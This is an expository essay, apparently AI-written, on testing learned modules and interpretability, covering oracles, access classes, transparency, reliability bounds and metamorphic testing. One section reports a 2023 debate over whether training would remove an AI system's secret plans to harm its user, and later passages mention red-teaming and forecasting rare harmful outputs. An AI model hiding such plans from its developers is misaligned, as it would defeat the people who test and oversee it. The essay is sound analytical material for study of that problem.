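# Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing of learned modules, and the prospects of interpretable hybrid systems

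## Modules, tests and learned components

Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing differ in how much the tester uses knowledge of the software's internals. A black-box tester supplies inputs and checks outputs, a white-box tester works from the code, and a grey-box tester works from partial knowledge of it. Software engineers developed these methods for programs written by people. Many systems now also contain learned modules, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Anyone with a copy of such a network can look at every number in it, but the numbers cannot be read like code, so a tester can have full access to a module's internals and still understand little about them.

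Some researchers have tried to close that gap by training networks in forms that people can read. Others build hybrid systems, in which a network handles perception, such as recognising what is in an image, and explicit rules handle the reasoning. Others try to turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program. Judging these attempts requires knowing what a tester can check in each part of a system, and the terms for describing that come from ordinary software testing.

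### Modules, specifications and oracles

A module, or component, is a part of a program with its own job and interface, meaning the inputs it accepts and the outputs it returns. A payroll program might have one module that looks up an employee's hours and another that computes the tax. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) is the introductory course text of ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. It separates component testing, which examines a module in isolation, from component integration testing, which examines the interfaces and interactions between modules. Further levels of testing cover the whole system and whether it meets its users' needs.

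Testing a module alone takes supporting code. *A measurement framework for object-oriented software testability* (Mouchawrab, Briand and Labiche, 2005) describes the two usual kinds: drivers, which run the test cases, and stubs, which stand in for other modules that the tested one depends on. With a stub that always returns forty hours, an engineer can test the tax module before anyone has written the real look-up. Integration tests are still necessary afterwards, because two modules can each pass their own tests and fail together, for example if the look-up returns minutes and the tax module expects hours.

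All of this requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A specification is a statement of what a module must do, precise enough to judge its outputs by. A test oracle is whatever makes that judgement in a given test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and defines an oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activities (inputs supplied, responses observed) to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may give no verdict on some sequences. For a program that squares its input, the rule *o* = *i*² is a complete specification and also an oracle that takes little effort to write, since one line covers infinitely many cases.

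Few programs come with such a convenient oracle. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Checking only that a program did not crash is a complete oracle, at least for programs that should never crash, but it is far from sound. When no automatic oracle will do, a person must judge the output, which is slow and expensive.

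Even with a perfect oracle, testing can reveal defects but cannot prove that there are none, and trying every input is feasible only in trivial cases. ISTQB lists both points among its basic principles. Most of the skill in testing therefore lies in choosing which inputs to try.

### One small function, tested three ways

Suppose a specification requires that a heating system be on when the temperature, in whole degrees, is 10 or lower, and off otherwise. A programmer makes a slip and writes "equals 10" where the specification has "10 or lower":

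```
function heating(t):
    if t == 10: return "on"
    else:       return "off"
```

A black-box tester ignores the code and derives tests from the specification. Suppose a function should return "on" for whole numbers up to 10 and "off" for 11 and above. The tester divides the inputs into these two groups and expects the function to treat all members of a group alike. One technique tests any single value from each group. Another, boundary value analysis, tests values at the edges of the groups, because programmers often misplace the boundaries. In an example from the ISTQB syllabus, the programmer writes x = 10 instead of x ≤ 10. The two-value form of boundary analysis tests 10 and 11, and the faulty function returns the correct result for both. The three-value form also tests 9, and the function fails.

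A white-box tester derives tests from the code and usually measures them by coverage, the share of the code's structure that they exercise. This function has two branches, one for each outcome of the comparison. Two tests, with inputs 10 and 11, exercise both branches and so reach 100% branch coverage without revealing the defect. Full coverage also cannot reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement. If the specification also required the heating to go off when a window is open, the code above would have no branch for this and could still reach full coverage, but a black-box test derived from the specification would reveal the omission.

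But the white-box tester can also find the fault by reading the code. Anyone who compares the line `t == 10` with the specification sees the mistake at once, without running anything. Unlike coverage, which needs only the structure of the code, this works only if the reader understands what the line means.

A grey-box tester knows something about how a function works inside, but not everything. Suppose the tester cannot see the code, but knows from a design note that the function makes a single comparison with a fixed threshold, and can read a log of each comparison's result. The tester still runs the function from outside, but now has a reason to try values around the threshold. When the input 9 produces the wrong output, the log shows that the comparison came out false, so the fault is in the comparison and not in the wiring to the boiler.

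In this usage, the colour of the box describes where the tests come from. Auditors of AI systems also use the terms for classes of access to a model. "Black-box" can also mean that a system's inside is hard to interpret, whether or not the tester may look at it. ASTQB's *ISTQB AI Testing v2.0 Sample Exam Answers* (2026), practice material from the American testing board, uses the term in this sense when it gives "black-box" as the correct answer to a question about the nature of AI-based systems in general.

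### Testability

Some modules are easier to test than others, even with the same oracle and budget. *A survey on software testability* (Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan, 2018) reviewed 208 papers on what makes software easier to test. The definitions it collected split about evenly between the ease of carrying out tests and the ease with which tests reveal faults. Controllability and observability were the factors mentioned most often. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Controllability and Observability* defines controllability as how easily a tester can provide inputs and bring about the behaviour of interest, and observability as how easily the tester can see whether the system behaved as expected. For a single component, Mouchawrab and colleagues add its internal state to both definitions. Testability in this sense is the ability to set a module's inputs and states and to observe the results.

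Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, gives tiny functions that fail these conditions. One multiplies its input by a variable stored elsewhere in the program. If the variable is 0, the input 3 gives 0; if something then changes the variable to 2, the same input gives 6. A tester who does not know about the variable sees inconsistent results. Freedman calls this a failure of observability, because the output does not depend on the visible input alone, and repairs it by making the hidden variable an explicit input. Another function returns the remainder after division by 3, though its declared output is any non-negative whole number. No input makes it return 7, and a tester cannot tell from outside whether that is a fault or the design. Narrowing the declared output to 0, 1 and 2 repairs this. Freedman acknowledges that, after such repairs, the version engineers test may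 no longer be the version they deploy.

The other family of definitions concerns hidden faults. Voas and Miller, whose work Mouchawrab and colleagues review, define testability as the probability that faulty software will fail on its next test run. The heating function does well by this measure, since it is wrong at every temperature below 10. If the programmer had written "lower than 10" instead, it would be wrong at exactly one temperature, and random tests could take a long time to hit it.

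### What a neural network is

From the outside, a neural network is a function like any other, taking numbers as input and returning numbers as output. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. A network that recognises digits might return ten scores, one per digit, with the highest taken as the answer.

The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a separate weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. It then passes the total through an activation function. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

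A neuron with two inputs might have weights 2 and −3 and bias 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For the inputs 0.5 and 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which ReLU replaces with 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

The weights and biases stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input. Even a small digit recogniser with 28 by 28 pixel images, one middle layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 79,510 weights and biases, and large modern networks have billions.

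A training program sets these numbers, which usually start as small random values. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the known correct answer, and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, usually many times, until the results are good enough. People decide how many layers there are, what counts as an error and which examples to use, but they do not write a rule that a closed loop above a tail is a 9. If the finished network relies on anything like that rule, it came from training and is spread over many weights, and no comment in the code identifies it.

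*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), a report from a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, treats this as a new way of programming, in which developers obtain a program from data instead of writing it. It also notes that the specifications of such programs are "inherently difficult to pin down". Developers often turn to training because nobody can write down what makes a patch of ink a 7, and for the same reason nobody can fully specify the program in terms of pixels. The oracle is then a person, or a label that a person gave the image earlier, and people will disagree about some scrawls. Testers usually run the network on labelled examples kept out of training and report how often it was right. They can infer little about the error rate from a single misread image, as ISTQB points out.

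Developers commonly freeze a network's weights before deployment. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so Freedman's hidden variable is mostly not the problem here.

A symbolic component is a part written as explicit rules, logic or code over named quantities. In the heating function, for example, `t` stands for a temperature and 10 for the threshold in the specification, so an engineer who changes the 10 to 12 knows what will happen before running it. Changing one of the 79,510 numbers in the digit recogniser is just as easy, but the engineer generally has to run the network to find out what the change does. A network on the tester's own computer is highly controllable and observable, because the tester can set and read every value in it. However, the tester has no statement of what any given internal value should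 be.

### Adding two handwritten digits

A toy task makes the difference easier to examine. A system receives two images, each of one handwritten digit, and must return the sum of the digits. Given images of a 3 and a 5, it should return 8.

Version A is a single network that takes the pixels of both images and returns one of the nineteen possible sums, from 0 to 18. It learns from pairs of images labelled with their correct sum. Its design has no part reserved for either digit and no instruction to add.

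Version B is a hybrid system. A digit reader, also a neural network, takes one image at a time and returns a digit. A symbolic component then applies the written rule of addition to the two digits. A tester can inspect the digits passed between the two parts, because they appear there as named quantities, such as a 3 and a 5.

The two versions do the same job from the outside, so the same black-box tests apply to both. Somebody has to label the images so that the oracle can check the sums. A weaker oracle could check only that the answer is a whole number from 0 to 18. It would be complete, since every correct sum passes, but far from sound, since it would also accept wrong sums, such as 11 for a 3 and a 5.

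A tester can examine different things inside each version. ISTQB recommends model testing for the learned model, conventional component tests for the conventional parts, and integration tests for the connections between them. Version B can be divided in this way. Its addition rule has only 100 possible pairs of inputs, so it is one of the trivial cases in which a tester can try every input. The digit reader can be tested separately, with digit labels as the oracle. But the reader is still an opaque neural network, and it is unclear how much the simple rule after it helps the tester. A correct final answer also may not show that the reader passed on the right digits, since an answer of 8 could come from a 3 and a 5 or from two 4s.

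Version A has no such seam. A tester can record every activation while the network processes the two images, but may not know which of them, if any, represents the first digit. Even if some group of neurons carries out the addition, the tester would still need a way to find it and to decide what counts as testing it alone.

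## Two meanings of white box: access and understanding

"White box" can refer to access or to understanding. Access is what a tester can see, run and change. Understanding is knowing what the parts compute, well enough to predict what the module will do with inputs nobody has tried. A tester who has a copy of Version A, the single network that adds two handwritten digits, can print every weight in it, but nobody can tell from the weights how it adds. Engineers who agree on these facts might still call the network a white box if they mean access, or a black box if they mean understanding.

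Common definitions of black-box models mix access and understanding. *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (Yue, 2024) repeats a definition from Affenzeller and colleagues, in which the insides of a black-box model are "either concealed or too complex to be analyzed". A developer can end the concealment by publishing the model file, but that doesn't make the model any less complex.

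### Classes of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes five classes of access that a developer might give outside auditors.

| Class | What the auditor gets | What this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can choose inputs and see outputs | Running test sets; searching for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities | Depends on the information; probabilities can guide a search for failures |
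| De facto white-box | Can run any process on the model indirectly, but cannot copy its weights | Using gradients, altering activations, studying internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and deployment, such as training data, source code and internal test results | Examining the developer's data and methods; designing better-aimed tests |

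Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A gradient lists how much a small change in each number in a calculation would raise or lower the result. The earlier example neuron, with weights 2 and −3 and an output of 1.5, has a gradient of (2, −3) with respect to its inputs, so raising the second input by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3. A black-box tester can estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input at a time and rerunning the module. This takes hundreds of runs for an image of 784 pixels, while a tester with the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

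De facto white-box access is meant for developers who fear leaks. The auditor might send a program to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues treat this as a very light shade of grey-box access that permits every technique full white-box access does, except copying the weights.

Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale. A person can have all the weights of a model and know nothing about its training data, or have extensive documentation and no way to run the model. Casper and colleagues also count source code as outside-the-box access, which may surprise a software tester, for whom reading the source code is the classic white-box method. The reason is that a network's source code mostly describes its layers and its training procedure, while its behaviour depends on the weights. For example, the developer of Version A could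 change only the labels, from the sum of the two digits to the first digit minus the second. There would still be nineteen possible answers, now from −9 to 9, so the same code would produce a network that subtracts.

Casper and colleagues use these classes to argue that audits need more than black-box access. Each class specifies what an auditor may access, and an auditor with full access may still not know how the model works.

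### Kinds of understanding

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) also distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that training will settle on a single solution.

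A formula that estimates the price of a flat as 50,000 plus 2,000 for each square metre has all three. Anyone can compute it by hand, the 2,000 is the price of an extra square metre, and statisticians can prove that the usual fitting method gives a single best answer as long as the flats in the data differ in size. With ten thousand inputs, the formula would no longer be simulatable, though the proof would still hold given enough data. If the inputs were also replaced with anonymous codes, the reader could not tell what the 2,000 meant, so the formula would lose decomposability too.

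Simulatability therefore depends on size as much as on the type of model. Lipton pointed out that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The single neuron above, for example, can be counted as a neural network, and a person could easily simulate it by hand.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, divided transparency differently in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), proposing three kinds for scientists who rely on large programs. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the machine and the data. An engineer may know that the heating function compares the temperature with a threshold, and which line does the comparing, but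 not know that on Tuesday a replacement sensor was reporting in Fahrenheit. The function then received 50 when the room was at 10 degrees Celsius, and left the heating off.

Run transparency is the closest of Creel's three kinds to access, because a good log supplies much of it. Functional transparency is the hardest to get from a log. A complete record of the activations in Version A shows what happened when the network added a 3 and a 5, but not what method it used or whether it would use the same method for a 7 and a 9.

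### Grey boxes made of theory and data

Engineers in system identification, the field that builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements, use the colours in yet another sense. Lennart Ljung, who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, grades models by how much physical knowledge goes into them. A white-box model comes entirely from theory. A black-box model is a flexible formula fitted to measurements without physical insight. A grey-box model takes its form from theory and its unknown constants from data. Torsten Bohlin's *Practical Grey-box Process Identification* (2006) is devoted to grey-box models.

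A heated room is a simple case. Heat escapes roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so the power needed to hold the room steady is

P = K × (T_in − T_out).

Physics supplies this form, but not the value of K, which depends on the walls, windows and draughts of the particular room. If 1,000 watts keep the room 20 degrees warmer than the street, K is 50 watts per degree, and the model predicts that keeping it 30 degrees warmer will take 1,500 watts. A white-box modeller would instead calculate K from the building plans. A black-box modeller might fit a neural network to a year of readings without specifying K.

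Some grey-box models now contain deep networks. Yue describes work by Takeishi and Kalousis, who join a theory-driven model to a neural network and study training penalties that keep the theory-driven part in use. In the heated room, a network might correct for sunshine through the windows. But a flexible network could also learn most of the heat loss. Training might then set K to 20, with the network accounting for the other 30 watts per degree. The predictions would be as good as before, but K would no longer describe the walls.

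In this usage, a model's colour depends on where its contents came from, not on who may look inside. Version B of the digit adder is grey in roughly this sense, since part of it is learned and part is written. A tester with all its weights and code has white-box access to a grey-box model, but may still not know how the digit reader works. Yue also gives a looser definition, which counts any combination of a black-box model and a white-box model as grey, such as a neural network combined with a linear regression. Averaging the outputs of those two would satisfy this definition without making the network any easier to understand.

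### Five cases that separate the scales

**A deep network with published weights.** Anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access, but often little outside-the-box access, because developers may publish weights without the training data. The user can record every activation in a run and read the code that performs the calculations. Functional transparency is mostly missing. The network also does badly on Lipton's list, because it performs too many calculations for a person to follow, a typical weight has no explanation of its own, and training from different random starting values gives different weights. Researchers have worked out parts of some networks, so understanding is a matter of degree.

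**Deliberately obfuscated source code.** Programmers sometimes scramble code to protect a trade secret or to hide something malicious. Here is a correct version of the heating function, mildly obfuscated:

```
function f(q):
    return ["off", "on"][((q - 11) >> 31) & 1]
```

The code subtracts 11 from the temperature, picks out the bit that marks a negative number, and uses that bit to choose a word from the list. A reader can see all of the code, but someone who knows the tricks still needs a few minutes to understand it. Real obfuscators produce code that is much harder to read. Cryptographers have asked whether an obfuscator could make having the code no more useful than querying the program from outside. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program, though this does not mean that a reader will be able to understand the code. Unlike most obfuscated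 code, a trained network has no clear original, written by a person, that a reader could try to recover.

**A huge lookup table.** Version B could replace its addition rule with an easily read table of 100 rows. A table that added the digits directly from the images would need 2^1568 rows, a number with 473 digits, even if every pixel were either black or white. Chess programmers have built tables covering every endgame position with up to seven pieces, hundreds of trillions of them. Each row is easy to understand, for example that White wins in a given position. Lipton noted that simulatability could refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A table like this is far too large to read in full, but a reader can find any answer in one step. Looking up that answer is the same as running the module, and the rows already read don't help with the next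 position unless the reader discovers a pattern that the table does not state.

A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about an input. Yue lists decision trees among the common white-box models, and for small trees few people would object. A balanced tree with 4,095 nodes has 2,047 questions and 2,048 endings. Any one decision takes only eleven questions, so a bank using the tree could show a customer exactly why it refused them a loan. It is much harder to see whether a higher income ever turns an approval into a refusal, because this requires comparing many of the 2,048 paths. A program can make those comparisons, but a person cannot keep them all in mind. If the questions are about the brightness of single pixels, even one path explains very little.

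On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone could read all 17 million lines, but at one line a second for eight hours a day, this would take about 590 days, without stopping to think about any of them.

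Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

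None of this required anybody to know why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) makes the same point about the checks, and adds that written versions of the argument had run to more than 250,000 pages. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three new results.

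Mathematicians began working to understand the proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) breaks the argument into fourteen components and traces the main difficulty to a single estimate about sums over primes. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a working guide in the style of classical number theory, and had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so the readable account was still incomplete at that point, even though the computer-checked proof was finished.

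Then, on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein records a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Cutting 17 million lines to 76,000 surely helps a reader, but the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. Understanding evidently depends on how the material is arranged as well as on its length.

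A machine could check whether the Lean proof was correct before people understood it, because each line of Lean has a defined meaning and the theorem is an exact specification. A tester can't check a digit-reading network this way, because its parts have no defined meaning and its task has no exact specification.

### The dispute over whether AIs are white boxes

In 2023 AI safety researchers argued about whether AI systems should be called black boxes or white boxes. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023), then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, called neural networks white boxes because developers have "full read-write access to their internals". Belrose compared training a network with raising a child. A parent cannot see which of a child's neurons are firing or adjust the connections between them, and has to rely on example, reward and punishment.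 A developer can use gradients to adjust every weight directly, as the standard training method, gradient descent, does at each step.

Belrose thought gradient descent almost impossible to trick. If a system were secretly planning to kill its user, the planning would be part of the computation that gradient descent adjusts. Gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and secret plans don't improve performance, so training would very probably make them rarer. Later that year Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded this argument in the essay *AI is easy to control*.

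Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objected in the comments under Belrose's first essay. Byrnes compared a trained model to a program with "a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation", and thought it absurd to say that anyone could analyse one with essentially no effort. Byrnes predicted that most software engineers would call a one-terabyte compiled program closer to a black box, even if they could inspect every bit of it. Belrose answered that even that program is a white box in a minimal sense, but would take a lot of work to change. A network with a trillion weights is easier to change, because gradients show which way to move each weight.

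Byrnes replied that being easy to mould and being easy to understand are hardly related. A black box can have knobs on the outside that change what it does. An old thermostat with a broken dial cannot be adjusted, yet anyone can understand it after a thirty-second explanation. Its metal strip bends with the heat and trips a switch at one fixed temperature. This distinction seems right, and the word "access" can hide it. White-box access in the scheme of Casper and colleagues includes permission to change a model as well as to look at it, and Belrose's argument relies mainly on the ability to change it.

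The same misunderstanding came up again in December. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, saw "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He counted having the weights as a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. Pope responded that the white-box argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability. The argument was that optimisation is better at controlling a system with access to its internals than without, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

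Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asked everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and to agree on two facts instead. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a large language model, a network trained to predict text, answered "apple" and not "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane or the programmers of an operating system can usually explain odd behaviour much sooner. The second is that anyone who trains such a model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do to even a mouse's brain. Byrnes did not think either fact alone was enough to make a person optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

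So both sides could accept the facts about access but disagreed about how much follows from them. Belrose and Pope must assume that good behaviour produced by training carries over to situations that training did not cover. Belrose acknowledged this in the comments, writing that developers can clearly steer behaviour in the training environment and that "The question is just whether this generalizes." Belrose expected that it would, and took the language models of the time as strong evidence. The critics who find the weights insufficient must assume that nobody can safely rely on a very capable system in new situations without knowing what its parts compute. That isn't obvious either, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. But those doctors had watched it work in many patients much like the next one, and a capable AI system may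 meet situations quite unlike anything in its tests.

Belrose and Pope are right that access is useful without understanding, since training adjusts a network's weights without understanding them. But gradient descent may not catch every problem. Suppose a neuron's total is below zero on every training example, so that ReLU sets its output to zero. Its weights then have no effect on the training error, so their gradients are zero and plain gradient descent leaves them unchanged. If an unusual input after deployment pushes the total above zero, the neuron will add something to the output that training never corrected. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually remove the neuron's effect, and this is the kind of preference for simple solutions that Belrose was relying on. A tester with white-box access could find the neuron by recording activations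 over the training set, but would still have to work out which inputs activate it and how it then changes the answer.

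## What testing by queries alone can show

A tester who can only send inputs to a module and read its outputs has to infer from the inputs tried how the module will behave on the rest, much as a pollster infers the views of a population from a sample. The conclusions the tester can justify depend on how many inputs were tried and how they were chosen, regardless of what goes on inside the module.

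### The bound from a clean run of tests

Suppose a module fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. For Version A of the digit adder, p is the share of image pairs for which it returns a wrong sum. A random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 100 tests will all pass about 37% of the time, so 100 passes in a row are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. With 300 tests, the probability that all pass falls to about 5%.

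Testers often treat 5% as the limit. The largest failure rate still compatible with n clean tests then satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the exact formula gives 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. Claiming a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests.

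This is usually called 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use, that the tests are independent, that an oracle correctly judges every output, and that the module behaves the same way in a test as in use.

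A tester who knows something about a module's structure can conclude more from the same number of tests. Passing 100 random tests supports only the claim that Version A's failure rate is below about 3%, while passing all 100 possible tests proves that Version B's addition rule is correct.

### Failure rates too small to measure

The arithmetic becomes discouraging when failures could kill people. A common requirement in civil aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system failing at exactly this rate would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement formally excludes software faults, but they thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers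 quantify other risks.

If failures arrive at a constant rate, the same bound applies to hours instead of tests. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that processes 10 inputs a second, as a flight-control system might, and is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on no more than about three inputs in a quadrillion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure.

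Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it. A tester who starts in ignorance and sees a program run for some number of hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Someone with strong reasons to trust the program can conclude more, but then most of the assurance comes from those reasons rather than the tests. A developer's good record does not help much either. If a developer has succeeded in all n previous attempts, a tester who started in ignorance should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

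Another approach is to let several programs vote. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, as Butler and Finelli report. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Three networks trained on the same digits would presumably have trouble with the same badly written 7s.

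According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

All of this applies to learned modules too, since the argument doesn't depend on how the software was made. Testing time is sometimes less of a problem for them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. A computer can run 3 million images through a small digit reader in minutes, but labelling those images at five seconds each would take one person more than 4,000 hours. Each retraining also changes the module's weights, so strictly the count of tests without a failure starts again at zero.

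Most learned modules are far from these limits. If a digit reader misreads 20 images in a random sample of 10,000, its failure rate is probably between 0.1% and 0.3%, which is all many users need to know. The limits matter when someone wants to claim that failures are extremely rare.

### Inputs missing from the sample

Suppose a digit reader misreads 0.1% of ordinary digits but 40% of sevens written with a crossbar. If one test digit in a thousand is a crossed seven, the measured error rate is 0.14%. In a country where one digit in twenty is a crossed seven, the same reader gets 2.1% wrong. The tester's measurement was correct, but only for the mix of digits tested. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that software's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

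A sample can also be smaller than it looks. If 10,000 test digits come from only 50 people, the digits are not independent, because each person writes in much the same way every time. For faults that depend on handwriting, the effective sample size is 50. A test with no errors then shows only that the module habitually misreads the handwriting of fewer than about 6% of people. Reusing a test set causes a related problem, because the set is no longer a fresh sample once developers have kept adjusting the module until it passes.

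Even a representative sample will miss most rare inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million causes a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a billion queries will produce about a thousand failures.

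Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such failures. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer many times may get a harmful one once. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful output for each test query and took the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, extreme values like these lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

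That is useful, although a factor of ten is a wide margin, and about a third of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments used the model's output probabilities, which is grey-box access. A tester without these probabilities would have to repeat each query many times.

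Attackers look for inputs that earlier testers missed rather than sampling at random. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) argues that an evaluation can give confidence that a model has a safety problem, but that a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test set. Dalrymple sees the same limit in red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke unsafe outputs, and would prefer a quantitative guarantee that covers a whole family of situations, which is closer to formal verification than to testing. "Very little" seems fair for attackers but too harsh for ordinary users whose requests resemble the tests, since the 3/n bound applies to them.

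### Outputs that nobody can check

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle, or if working out the right answers is too difficult in practice. This is common, because people often write programs to find answers they don't know.

Learned modules have a version of the same problem, since human labels provide an oracle only for the inputs that people have labelled.

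Metamorphic testing works without an oracle by checking how outputs relate to one another. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) used such a method on four face-recognition systems from industry. They added glasses or makeup to photographs, or changed the hair, and expected the software to recognise the same person as before.

A tester can do this with Version A of the digit adder without labelling any images. Swapping the two images must leave the sum unchanged. A stricter test takes four images, a, b, c and d. If f(a, b) is the module's answer for the first two, then a module that really adds must satisfy

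f(a, b) + f(c, d) = f(a, d) + f(c, b),

because each side adds up the same four digits. If the left side comes to 17 and the right side to 16, at least one of the four answers is wrong, though the tester doesn't yet know which.

A few thousand unlabelled images provide more tests of this kind than anyone could run. But a module that reads every 7 as a 1 and then adds correctly satisfies both relations, and so does a module that always answers 8. A metamorphic relation is a complete oracle, in the sense used earlier, but usually not a sound one. After n tests without a failure, the 3/n bound therefore applies to how often the module violates the relation, and its rate of wrong answers may be much higher.

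The tester also has to choose alterations that preserve the meaning of the input. Turning an image upside down, for example, changes a 6 into a 9. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, adds that this approach only works with alterations a program can carry out, and that artificial alterations may produce inputs the module would never meet in use.

### Modules that behave differently under test

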